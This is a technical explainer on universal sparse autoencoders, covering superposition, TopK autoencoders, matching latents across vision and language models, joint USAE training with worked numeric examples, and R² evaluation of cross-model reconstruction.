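# Universal sparse autoencoders: one shared feature dictionary for several neural networks

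## Sparse autoencoders and the difficulty of comparing two networks

A universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) describes the internal states of several neural networks with one shared list of components. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for vision models, and other groups have since adapted the idea to language models. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal numbers. Most of that work covers one network at a time and must be repeated for each new model. A shared list would let researchers apply an explanation of one network to another and help them test whether networks of different design learn to represent the same things. The bolder conjecture that networks converge on a single picture of the world is called the Platonic representation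 hypothesis.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A transformer, the design behind most language models and many vision models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and images into square patches. Each layer then computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token or patch. The length of the list depends on the model. It is 512 numbers in Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B.

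An activation of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space. The network uses this space to represent properties of the input, such as fur in a patch or a token's place inside a date. Interpretability researchers call these properties features. Each coordinate of the space corresponds to one neuron, but early evidence suggested that features do not each have their own neuron. For example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, its explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variance in only 5,203 cases, or 1.7%, according to the blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

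Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a possible cause in networks small enough to understand fully. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network uses this extra room to give each of several thousand features its own direction, with some interference between them. The interference is tolerable because most features are absent from most inputs, and two overlapping directions interfere only when both features are present. Each neuron is one axis of the space. If the hypothesis holds, many feature directions have a small component along that axis, so the neuron appears to respond to a jumble of features.

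Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American AI startup, disputed this reading in October 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He argued that the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes, and that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that partial explanations of single neurons will add up to a complete picture.

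### The ordinary sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, researchers have to find them without knowing in advance what they represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* tried this in 2023 with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on recorded activations while the original network stays frozen. An SAE rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list.

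Thasarathan and colleagues build on the TopK version, which Gao and colleagues published in 2024. Its encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation A and multiplies the result by a matrix W, which yields one score for each unit of the autoencoder. These units are the latents. The TopK rule keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the resulting list, almost all zeros, is the code Z. The decoder multiplies each surviving value by a direction that belongs to that latent and adds up the products. All the directions together form the dictionary D, and the sum is the reconstruction Â:

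Z = TopK(W(A − b))

Â = ZD

Take activations of two numbers, four latents, K = 1 and b = 0. Let the dictionary directions be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and let W have the same four vectors as its rows. Then for the activation A = (2.9, 4.2):

W(A − b) = (2.9, 4.2, 5.1, −0.2), so Z = (0, 0, 5.1, 0)

Â = 5.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.06, 4.08), which misses A by a distance of 0.2

Training adjusts W, b and D to reduce that distance, the reconstruction loss ‖A − ZD‖, over a large collection of activations. It uses no labels, so a person or another model names a latent afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

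The autoencoder deliberately uses four directions for a two-number activation, since superposition implies more features than dimensions. The SAEs in *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) have 24,576 latents for activations of 768 numbers, a ratio of 32 to 1. With so many latents and no limit on how many could be active, an autoencoder could copy its input in countless ways without revealing anything about it. A tight limit makes the loss favour directions that recur across many inputs, and a person can name a fair number of those. Wang and colleagues used an older method to obtain sparsity, adding a penalty on the latents' total activity to the loss, whereas TopK fixes the number of active latents.

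Scale is one of two practical matters that come up in every later design. Doubling a latent's value and halving the length of its dictionary direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the size of the value is meaningless until that length is fixed. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) resets every dictionary direction to a standard length at each training step, so that all the information about strength is in the code.

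The other is dead latents, which never, or almost never, become active. They are a side effect of TopK. Only the K most active latents contribute to the reconstruction, so the loss trains only those, and a latent that is never among them doesn't improve. A dictionary with thousands of latents may therefore use far fewer. The usual remedy, which Ognev and colleagues also adopt, is an extra loss term with a small weight (1/32 in their case) that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

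### Why two dictionaries do not line up

If a researcher trains one SAE on each of two networks, latent 17 of one SAE has no relation to latent 17 of the other. In the toy example, swapping latents 1 and 3 in both W and D leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The loss does not depend on the numbering, so the random starting weights determine which latent gets which number. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that even identically trained SAEs learn partly different latents, so no renumbering would match them all.

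The numbering problem has a fairly direct solution when both SAEs work in the same space. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of medical image segmentation, compares SAEs from two datasets by the cosine similarity of their weight vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one assignment, then pairs the latents, and a pair counts as shared only if its similarity exceeds 0.8.

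Dictionary directions from two different networks usually can't be compared by cosine similarity, which is undefined between a vector of 768 numbers and a vector of 2,304. Even when the widths match, each network's activation space has its own orientation. In principle, one could rotate all of a layer's activations and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. The network would compute the same outputs, but every dictionary direction would change. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) treats permutation and rotation as separate obstacles and solves each with a different method.

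### Matching units after training

If two networks receive the same images or text, a researcher can record when each unit responds and pair the units whose responses rise and fall together. This method, called post-hoc matching, works even if the networks' activation spaces have different widths and orientations. Its first large demonstration used individual neurons, without SAEs.

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Amil Dravid and three co-authors searched eight vision models for shared units. They chose a mix of image classifiers, self-supervised and text-supervised models, and three generators that produce images from random noise. They made 1,600 images with a generator and fed these to a second, non-generating model. They scaled each neuron's map of responses across the image to a common size, then computed the Pearson correlation between every neuron of the generator and every neuron of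 the other model, over all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the five most correlated with the other. Finally, they linked pairs that shared a generator neuron, which gave matches across several models, and merged near-duplicates.

Around 50 concepts typically emerged this way, including object parts, contours and colours. The researchers did not report what share of neurons had a counterpart in another network, so the result shows that common units exist but not how much of any network they make up. Correlation also cannot separate a feature from its usual surroundings. For example, in a picture with no visible tongue, a unit for a dog's tongue fired in two models where the tongue would normally be.

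Three years later, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) partly answered the question of how many neurons match. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, they applied a stricter version of the matching to language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by more than half. Untrained networks yielded hardly any matches, which rules out the matching procedure as the source of the trend. Dravid and colleagues attribute the falling share to superposition. In their explanation, a neuron that carries a single common feature recurs across networks, while one that mixes many features mixes them differently in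 each network.

That explanation makes SAE latents the more promising thing to match, and two groups tried it on language models in October 2024. Wang and colleagues compared two networks with different architectures: the transformer Pythia-160M and the similarly sized Mamba-130M, which replaces attention with a running internal state. Both networks were trained on the same text and use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE after every layer of both networks, ran a million tokens through them, and recorded each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent in any layer. These correlations averaged 0.74, and over 30% were above 0.95. Raw neurons compared the same way showed almost no similarity.

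Wang and colleagues compared the average of 0.74 with two baselines. A second Pythia, trained from a different random start, scored 0.76, and a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia scored 0.81. If these scores are taken at face value, most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 comes from the SAEs, and only about 0.02 comes from the change of architecture.

The matches above 0.95 deserve somewhat less weight, because pairs scoring close to 1 were mostly very simple latents that respond to individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. Any two models trained on the same tokens are likely to learn similar latents of this kind. Latents for more complex themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. The two latents in these pairs responded to the same theme, but most strongly to different examples. The procedure can also match several Pythia latents to the same Mamba latent,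 so the 30% figure is not the share of latents with a one-to-one match.

Lan and colleagues were stricter about what counts as a pair. They compared eight pairs of transformers, including Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, mostly using SAEs that other groups had already published. They again matched each latent with its most correlated latent in the other model. Then they discarded latent pairs that activated most strongly on padding, spaces or punctuation, pairs that shared no keyword among their five most strongly activating tokens, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. Typically, 20% of the latent pairs remained, with a range of 10% to 30%, but 7% remained for two Llama models of 8 billion parameters.

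After resolving the permutation problem, Lan and colleagues tested whether the remaining latents are also arranged similarly in the two dictionaries. They used singular value canonical correlation analysis, a similarity score that ignores rotation and reaches 1 when a linear map can align the two sets of directions perfectly. The score between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. This is decent evidence that the two models share more than isolated coincidences. However, it applies only to the minority of latents that passed the filter, and Lan and colleagues report that filtering itself raised the scores considerably. The method does not test the other 80%, which may reflect real differences between the networks or just accidents of training two SAEs separately.

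### Training one dictionary instead

Post-hoc matching is still used, and some evidence supports it. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) reports that for images and text, separate SAEs aligned afterwards by correlation recover features more accurately than a single SAE for both. In the single SAE, image and text directions compete for the same columns of one weight matrix. A USAE avoids this competition because each network has its own encoder and dictionary, and the networks share only the list of latents.

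The practical objections to matching are harder to answer. Matching needs a separate search for every pair of networks, which means 45 searches for ten networks. Thasarathan and colleagues add that it offers no way to translate an activation from one network into another network's space. For language models, the correlation methods of 2024 also required a common tokenizer, which models from different companies usually lack.

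Training one dictionary jointly on several networks could remove the matching step. If one code has to reconstruct the activations of every network, each latent gets a direction in each network's space, and latent 17, for example, means the same thing in all of them from the start. A single description of it could then serve for every network. Ognev and colleagues trained such a dictionary on four language models with different tokenizers. Its latent values correlated across the models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate SAEs matched after training. Some of that advantage follows directly from the training objective, which rewards agreement, so the result is better evidence of the dictionary's usefulness than of how similar the four models were to begin with.

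## How a universal sparse autoencoder is built and trained

To build a USAE, Thasarathan and colleagues make one copy of the TopK autoencoder's parts for each model, while all the models share one numbered list of latents. Model i has encoder weights Wᵢ, an offset bᵢ and a dictionary Dᵢ, and its encoder turns its activations Aᵢ into a code in the usual way:

Z = TopK(Wᵢ(Aᵢ − bᵢ))

An ordinary SAE would now decode Z back into model i's activation space and stop there. A USAE decodes the same Z into the space of every model j, including i itself:

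Âⱼ = ZDⱼ

The loss is the sum of all the reconstruction errors. For three models it is:

‖A₁ − ZD₁‖ + ‖A₂ − ZD₂‖ + ‖A₃ − ZD₃‖

If model 1 supplied the code, the first term measures self-reconstruction and the other two measure cross-reconstruction. A code that describes only model 1 therefore scores poorly. A code scores well only if the directions of its active latents in the other two dictionaries add up to what those models computed for the same piece of the image.

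The models can have different widths because each dictionary's directions have the same dimension as its own model's activations, while the code has the same length for all models. Each model has its own encoder and dictionary, with no shared weights. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that a USAE aligns only the numbering of the latents, while the directions stay in each model's private space, and that every additional model needs another encoder and dictionary. This description is accurate, but how much it matters depends on the purpose. Matching numbering is enough to give latent 17 one label across the models, but not to reuse a finished dictionary on a new model.

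A USAE computes each code from one model's activations, so that model alone determines which latents are active. A crosscoder instead sums the encodings of several sources into one code. After training a USAE, a researcher can run a single model on an image, compute the code, and predict the other models' activations without running them.

### The three vision models

Thasarathan and colleagues trained their USAE on three widely used image models. All three are transformers, but they learned from very different signals.

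- **ViT**, short for vision transformer, is the name of a design and also of the particular model here. It learned by supervised classification: it received photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and had to predict each one's category.
- **SigLIP** learned from images paired with captions. An image encoder and a separate text encoder each produce a vector, and training pulls the vectors of a matching image and caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The USAE uses activations from the image encoder only.
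- **DINOv2** had neither labels nor captions. A "student" network receives one view or crop of an image and must match the output of a "teacher" network that receives another. In a second exercise, some patches are hidden from the student, which must predict the teacher's output for them.

The researchers picked these models because they were trained in different ways. Their architectures vary much less, since none of the three is a convolutional network, the older design that slides small filters across an image. Latents common to all three could therefore reflect properties of transformers as well as of images. Zhu and Luo repeated USAE training on the same three models as a baseline, and also tested their own method on a convolutional network, ConvNeXt.

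### One training step

As with an ordinary SAE, the vision models stay frozen. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick one model at random and call it i.
2. Encode a batch of model i's activations, which gives the code Z.
3. Decode Z with every model's dictionary.
4. Compare each reconstruction with the activations that the model in question produced for the same patches, and add up the errors.
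5. Compute the gradients, which record how the total error would respond to a small change in each weight.
6. Let model i's optimiser, the routine that adjusts weights according to their gradients, take one step. This optimiser controls only model i's encoder and dictionary.

Thasarathan and colleagues encode one model at each step and decode its code into every model, a compromise between two schemes they rejected. The first encodes all the models at every step and decodes every code into every model. Its memory and computation grow too fast, since three models need nine reconstructions per step and ten models need a hundred. The second draws a random pair of models, encodes one and decodes into the other. It needs the least computation per step but converges slowly. With three models, each step trains only one of the nine possible pairings of encoder and decoder, while the compromise trains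 three that share an encoder.

Each training step updates one encoder and one dictionary, so encoders and dictionaries are updated equally often. If every step updated all three dictionaries, each dictionary would be updated three times as often as each encoder.

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) argue in *SPARC* that the random draw can make training unstable and leave some models' latents less well trained than others'. Their method, which also makes all models select the same latents, encodes activations from every model at every step. They ran it on three sources of activations, so encoding all of them is evidently feasible at that scale. Saving compute is a stronger reason to use the random draw with ten models than with the three that Thasarathan and colleagues used.

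### A worked step with two models

Suppose model P's activations have two numbers each and model Q's have three. The models share four latents, K is 2, and the offsets are zero. For one image patch, P's activation is (2.5, 2) and Q's is (1.4, 2, 2.4). The random draw picks P, so P's encoder computes the scores.

| Latent | P's encoder weights | Score | Value in the code | Direction in P's dictionary | Direction in Q's dictionary |
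|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.5) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

TopK keeps latents 2 and 4, so Z = (0, 2, 0, 1). Both dictionaries decode this one code:

Â for P = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0) = (2.2, 1.6)

Â for Q = 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0, 0) = (1, 1.2, 1.6)

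P's reconstruction misses by (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.5. Q's misses by (0.4, 0.8, 0.8), a distance of 1.2. The loss is 1.7.

Both reconstructions are too small, so larger values for latents 2 and 4 would reduce the error for both models. Raising latent 2 by a tiny amount would reduce P's error by 1.00 times that amount and Q's by 0.93 times. So nearly half of the gradient for the part of P's encoder that computes latent 2 comes from Q's error.

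P's optimiser now takes one plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01, with the offsets held at zero. The values of latents 2 and 4 rise to about 2.20 and 1.10, and P's two active directions shift slightly towards the part that was missing. P's error falls from 0.50 to 0.20. Q's error also falls, from 1.20 to 0.98, although none of Q's weights have changed.

The loss has only loose control over which latents a model selects. Suppose that, in the same example, the next draw picks Q, and Q's encoder activates latents 1 and 2 for this patch, with values 1 and 2. P's reconstruction then uses direction 1 from P's dictionary instead of direction 4, and it gets much worse. Activating latent 4 would fix this, but TopK passes no gradient to latents it leaves out, so training on this patch cannot directly raise Q's score for latent 4. It can only lower the score for latent 1 until latent 4's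 score is higher.

### Which weights move

In the published pseudocode, the backward pass computes gradients for the chosen encoder and every dictionary, but only the chosen model's optimiser then takes a step. In the worked example, Q's dictionary also received a gradient that would have moved its directions towards the missing (0.4, 0.8, 0.8), but the gradient had no immediate effect because Q's optimiser took no step.

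If the program discards such unused gradients, each dictionary changes only when its own model supplied the code, so it trains only on self-reconstruction, as in a dedicated SAE. The cross-reconstruction terms then affect only the encoders. Model P's encoder has to produce codes that model Q's dictionary can already decode, and that dictionary has adapted to the codes from Q's encoder. In effect, each encoder learns to approximate the codes that the others would produce for the same patch.

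But the program may not discard these gradients. PyTorch, the usual framework for this work, adds each new gradient to the stored ones until the program clears them, and the pseudocode has no line that does this. Pseudocode often omits that line, but here its position affects what the dictionaries learn.

| What the program clears, and when | What trains model j's dictionary |
|---|---|
| All gradients, at every step | Codes from model j only |
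| The chosen model's gradients, just before the backward pass | Codes from model j only |
| The chosen model's gradients, just after its optimiser step | Codes from all models |
| Nothing, ever | A running total of all gradients since the start, which would probably ruin training |

The third rule works because the unused gradients are stored until model j is next selected. With three models, an average of two steps pass between selections. The gradients from those two steps, which come from other models' codes, are applied together with model j's own. They are still current with respect to model j's dictionary, which has not changed since they were computed.

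On their project page, Thasarathan and colleagues write that training aligns both encoders and decoders, because every decoder must reconstruct from any model's code. This description best fits the third rule. Under the first two, the loss includes that requirement, but training never updates the decoders to meet it. However, programmers normally clear gradients just before the backward pass, so it is more likely that training aligns the models through the encoders alone.

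Anyone reproducing the method can check the position of this call in the code linked from Thasarathan and colleagues' ICML 2025 paper. The Kempner Institute's *Overcomplete*, a software library whose makers list the USAE paper among the research it contributed to, does not show where the call belongs. Its introductory example trains one autoencoder with one optimiser, so there are no unused gradients.

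The difference matters most for latents that only one model uses, such as one that DINOv2's encoder activates often and SigLIP's encoder never does. If each dictionary trains only on its own model's codes, SigLIP's direction for this latent keeps its random starting value. Each time DINOv2's code activates the latent, the decoder adds a random vector to SigLIP's reconstruction, and the resulting error trains DINOv2's encoder to activate the latent less. Training would then suppress latents that only one model uses and favour shared ones. If the third rule applies, SigLIP's dictionary can learn a sensible direction for the latent or shrink it to nearly zero.

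An extra loss term for dead latents would reduce this effect, because it also trains latents that TopK leaves out. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the source of the TopK design, a latent typically counts as dead after 10 million tokens without activating, and the extra term typically trains the 512 dead latents with the highest scores.

Separate optimisers are also necessary because Thasarathan and colleagues use Adam, which keeps a running average of past gradients for each weight. A single Adam optimiser for all the models could keep changing an unchosen dictionary through momentum, even if its current gradient were zero. With one optimiser per model, the unchosen weights do not change.

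### Preparing the activations

The loss compares the models patch by patch, so row 50 of each model's activations must correspond to the same part of the same image. The three models' activations are not initially aligned this way.

ViT and DINOv2 add a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. SigLIP has no class token, so Thasarathan and colleagues remove it from the other two models. Keeping it at the front of the token list would shift every ViT and DINOv2 patch one place relative to SigLIP's.

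The models also differ in patch size. SigLIP and ViT use patches of 16 × 16 pixels, whereas DINOv2 uses patches of 14 × 14. An image of 224 × 224 pixels therefore gives SigLIP and ViT a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, and DINOv2 a 16 × 16 grid of 256. The researchers interpolate DINOv2's grid to match the other two. Keeping only DINOv2's first 196 patches would not align them, because the 196th patch is in the bottom right corner of the smaller grid but near the left edge of the thirteenth row in the larger one. Interpolation blends the activations of neighbouring patches, so the USAE reconstructs a slightly smoothed version of what DINOv2 computed.

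If positions were mismatched, the code for a patch of sky in one model might have to reconstruct another model's activation for a bird. The encoder could predict the bird from the sky only to the extent that the two tend to occur in the same picture. The loss would still fall during training, but the shared latents would probably come to represent properties of whole images, such as the type of scene or the overall colour. Latents for small parts, such as a bolt or a dog's face, depend on matched positions.

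The models' activations also differ in scale. If all of Q's activations and dictionary directions in the worked example were ten times as large, Q's error would be 12 instead of 1.2, or 96% of the total loss. Raising latent 2 slightly would reduce Q's error 9.3 times as much as P's, so P's encoder would be trained almost entirely to reduce Q's error. Fixing the length of the dictionary directions wouldn't solve the problem, because reconstructing Q's activations would then require code values ten times as large as reconstructing P's, and the two models share one code.

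Thasarathan and colleagues standardise each model's activations by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, both computed from 1,000 random training samples. They say this preserves the relationship between the sizes and directions of activations. That is true of the centred activations if each model has a single standard deviation. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation would stretch the space unevenly and change the directions.

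Scale causes less trouble for a dedicated SAE. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) centred the activations without rescaling them. Because the raw error depends on scale, the paper judged the result mainly by explained variance, which was 0.9978. Scale therefore affected only the choice of metric. But a USAE adds the errors of several models together during training, so differences in scale would determine which model the latents reconstruct best.

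### Settings and the choice of error

The USAE in the main experiments has 6,144 latents, eight times 768, the largest activation width among the three models. For a model of that width, the encoder and dictionary each have about 4.7 million weights. Thasarathan and colleagues trained the USAE on the ImageNet training images and kept the validation images for evaluation. Training took about three days on a single Nvidia RTX 6000 graphics processor, so a university group can repeat it. After a short warm-up, the learning rate of each model's Adam optimiser falls gradually from 0.0003 to 0.000001.

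All the activations come from each model's last layer. The researchers cite earlier work in which last-layer activations made concepts easier to extract and their importance easier to estimate. They leave other layers to future research, so their dictionary describes the three models' final representations but gives little information about how earlier layers produce them.

The formula for Z omits two of the encoder's steps. After multiplying by Wᵢ, the encoder applies batch normalisation, which rescales each latent's scores to a standard mean and spread across the batch. TopK ranks the latents against one another, so without this rescaling a latent could be selected just because its weights are large. A ReLU then sets negative scores to zero. If fewer than K scores are positive, fewer than K latents are active, so K is an upper limit on the number of active latents.

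The main text and the appendix measure the error differently. The equations and the pseudocode use the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared errors over the whole batch. In the appendix, Thasarathan and colleagues report that they replaced this kind of loss with an L1 loss, the sum of the absolute errors, because training went better and the latents were easier to interpret. The L1 loss is separate from the sparsity penalty in older SAEs, since TopK still enforces sparsity.

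In the worked example, the L1 errors would be 0.7 for P and 2.0 for Q, instead of 0.5 and 1.2. With the Frobenius norm, the patches and coordinates with the largest errors have the most influence on training, while L1 gives every coordinate a gradient of the same magnitude, regardless of the size of its error. When summed over coordinates, L1 also gives more weight to wider models. Since the appendix describes the experiments themselves, a replication should probably use L1.

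These settings may not work with more models. Thasarathan and colleagues noticed that training became more sensitive to its settings as they added models, and they had to search for settings that worked.

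## Measuring how well one model's code reconstructs another

Because the training loss depends on the scale of the activations, researchers score reconstructions with R², the share of the activations' variance that a reconstruction captures. Thasarathan and colleagues define it as:

R² = 1 − ‖A − Â‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²

Here A holds a model's activations for a set of test patches, Â holds the reconstructions, and Ā repeats the average activation for every patch. The numerator is the total squared error of the reconstruction, and the denominator is the total squared error from guessing the average. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the average. It has no lower limit, because a reconstruction can be arbitrarily worse than the average.

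Three models give nine pairings of encoder and dictionary, each with its own score. Researchers arrange these scores in a matrix, with self-reconstruction on the diagonal and cross-reconstruction everywhere else. Each pair of different models has two scores, one for each direction, and these can differ. If model P represents colours and shapes while model Q represents only colours, P's code contains enough information to reconstruct Q, but Q's code lacks the shape information needed to reconstruct P.

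Suppose the second column below lists Q's activations for four test patches. Their average is (2, 1), and their squared distances from it add up to 16.

| Patch | Q's activation | Reconstruction from Q's code | Reconstruction from P's code | The same with P's values too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (3.5, 1) | (3, 1) | (8, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 1) | (−4, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (2, 2.5) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
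| 4 | (2, −1) | (2, −0.5) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Total squared error | | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| R² | | 0.94 | 0.38 | −1.5 |

P's code captures half of the movement in the first coordinate and none in the second, so the score is 0.38. In the last column, the code has the same information about the first coordinate, but the reconstruction moves three times as far in that coordinate as Q's actual activation. The score drops to −1.5, although P's code still distinguishes patch 1 from patch 2 perfectly.

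Negative scores also occur in practice. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues got −4.5 when they decoded caption codes into an image model's space, using a variant of their method in which each model chooses its own latents. Ognev and colleagues got −42 after removing the step that rescales codes between their four language models, whose activations differ in typical length by three orders of magnitude. A negative score therefore doesn't prove that two models have nothing in common.

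### The limit on an off-diagonal score

Even with the scales corrected, one model's code can only reconstruct what it can predict about the other. Take a single quantity y in the target model, and let x be the source model's best counterpart to it. Rescale both to mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be their correlation. If bx is the prediction of y, its mean squared error is:

1 − 2br + b²

The error is smallest at b = r, where it equals 1 − r², so R² is r². A correlation of 0.7 limits R² to 0.49, and a correlation of 0.45 limits it to about 0.20. Longer training or a larger dictionary can't raise a linear prediction above this limit. For a whole activation, the limit is the average of r² over the target's coordinates, weighted by each coordinate's variance. TopK and the ReLU make the USAE's encoder slightly non-linear, so the limit is not quite strict.

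At the optimum, b = r, the prediction varies less than the real quantity. But a USAE uses the same code values for self-reconstruction, which needs them at full strength. If the values pass to the other model without being shrunk, b is 1 and R² is only 2r − 1.

| Correlation r | Best possible R² | R² without shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.20 |

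Training could shorten the directions in the target's dictionary to compensate, but this would worsen the target's self-reconstruction. The learned lengths are a compromise, so weakly correlated quantities can lower a cross-reconstruction score even though they carry some shared information.

The limit also makes intermediate scores ambiguous. A score of 0.20 could mean that the source predicts every part of the target's activation with a correlation of about 0.45, or that it predicts a fifth of the variance perfectly and the rest not at all. Only the second case would suggest a clean division into shared and private features.

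### The original scores

Thasarathan and colleagues computed the matrix for ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2 on ImageNet's validation images. Self-reconstruction scored highest, and all six cross-reconstruction scores were positive, which they interpret as evidence of shared features. This criterion is lenient, since even a score of 0.01 would meet it.

The paper's appendix lists one score per model for each of three datasets: ImageNet, the texture photographs of DTD and the celebrity faces of CelebA. The mean squared error is in brackets. The USAE was trained only on ImageNet.

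| Model | ImageNet | DTD | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.61 (0.39) | 0.54 (0.38) | 0.52 (0.48) |
| DINOv2 | 0.77 (0.19) | 0.69 (0.26) | 0.75 (0.22) |
| ViT | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.46 (0.56) | 0.45 (0.69) |

The appendix does not name the model that supplied each code, but these are probably self-reconstruction scores. Dedicated SAEs scored about 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for the other two, so cross-reconstruction would be unlikely to reach such values.

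The dictionary works fairly well on unfamiliar images, though ViT's score drops by about a quarter on faces. A general weakness of R² is that part of a drop between datasets can come from the test images alone. SigLIP's error is slightly lower on textures (DTD) than on ImageNet, yet its R² falls from 0.61 to 0.54. Dividing the error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the activations, which is about 1.0 on ImageNet and 0.83 on DTD. SigLIP's activations vary less across texture photographs, so guessing the average gives a smaller error there, and the same dictionary error yields a lower R².

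Thasarathan and colleagues take DINOv2's high scores as a sign that its features are sparser and easier to decompose. That may be right, but a model also scores well if a few directions account for most of the variance in its activations, because a few latents can then capture most of that variance.

### Three retrained versions

Three other groups have trained USAEs as baselines for their own methods, with very different results.

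| Evaluation | Models | One activation describes | Mean self-reconstruction | Mean cross-reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues | CLIP's image and text encoders, DINOv2 | A whole image or caption | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Zhu and Luo | ViT, SigLIP, DINOv2 | An image patch | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Ognev and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2, Gemma-3 | The end of a short stretch of text | 0.76 | 0.64 |

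Zhu and Luo come closest to repeating the original experiment. Their self-reconstruction score of 0.61 is near the original ImageNet average of 0.66. Their cross-reconstruction score of 0.20 is a rough guide to how far above zero the original off-diagonal scores are likely to be. On this evidence, a code from one of the three vision models captures about a third as much of another model's variance as that model's own code does.

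Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report averages that obscure a failure on one model. CLIP, like SigLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder trained on captioned pictures.

| Reconstructed activations | Code from CLIP image | Code from CLIP text | Code from DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP image | 0.506 | 0.389 | 0.421 |
| CLIP text | 0.474 | 0.616 | 0.454 |
| DINOv2 | 0.017 | −0.005 | 0.111 |

The four cross scores into CLIP average 0.43, while the two into DINOv2 are practically zero. DINOv2's encoder evidently extracts useful information, because its code helps to reconstruct CLIP. DINOv2's activations are not unusually hard to reconstruct either. The SPARC dictionary that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained on the same data scored 0.69 on them, and the original USAE scored 0.77 on DINOv2 patches. The near-zero scores therefore seem to result from a problem with this training run.

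The scale of the activations is one possible cause. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used the published USAE code with their own data pipeline, and they do not list standardising each model's activations among their settings. A shared code needs this step when the dictionary directions have a fixed length, as they did here. The amount of training also differs. Their training images yield one activation each, so 50 passes over 1.7 million images give at most 85 million activations, while a single pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images gives about 250 million patches.

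A larger run by the same group raises doubts about the scores. It used ten image and text encoders, and the score depended almost entirely on which encoder was being reconstructed. E5, a text encoder, scored 0.794 from its own code and at least 0.790 from every other code, including those of models given only the image. DINOv2 scored between −0.005 and 0.011 whichever model's code was used. Taken literally, these scores mean that DINOv2's code for an image predicts E5's representation of the caption almost as well as E5's own code does. The SPARC dictionary scored only 0.32 on the same pair.

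A more likely explanation is that reproducing the average activation raised the score. Text encoders often produce vectors with a large common component, so a constant guess would then score well. This is a conjecture, because the formula that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues published subtracts the average correctly. If the conjecture is right, the CLIP scores in the smaller run are probably too high as well.

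### Why the figures are not on one scale

The same reconstructions can get different R² scores depending on how the results are averaged. Suppose one patch has a squared distance of 9 from the average and another has a squared distance of 1, and the squared error is 0.9 for both. Scoring each patch separately gives 0.9 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.50. Pooling the errors and distances first gives 1 − 1.8/10, or 0.82. Ognev and colleagues pool across all test positions. Zhu and Luo report a mean token-level R², which may mean they scored each patch separately and averaged the results.

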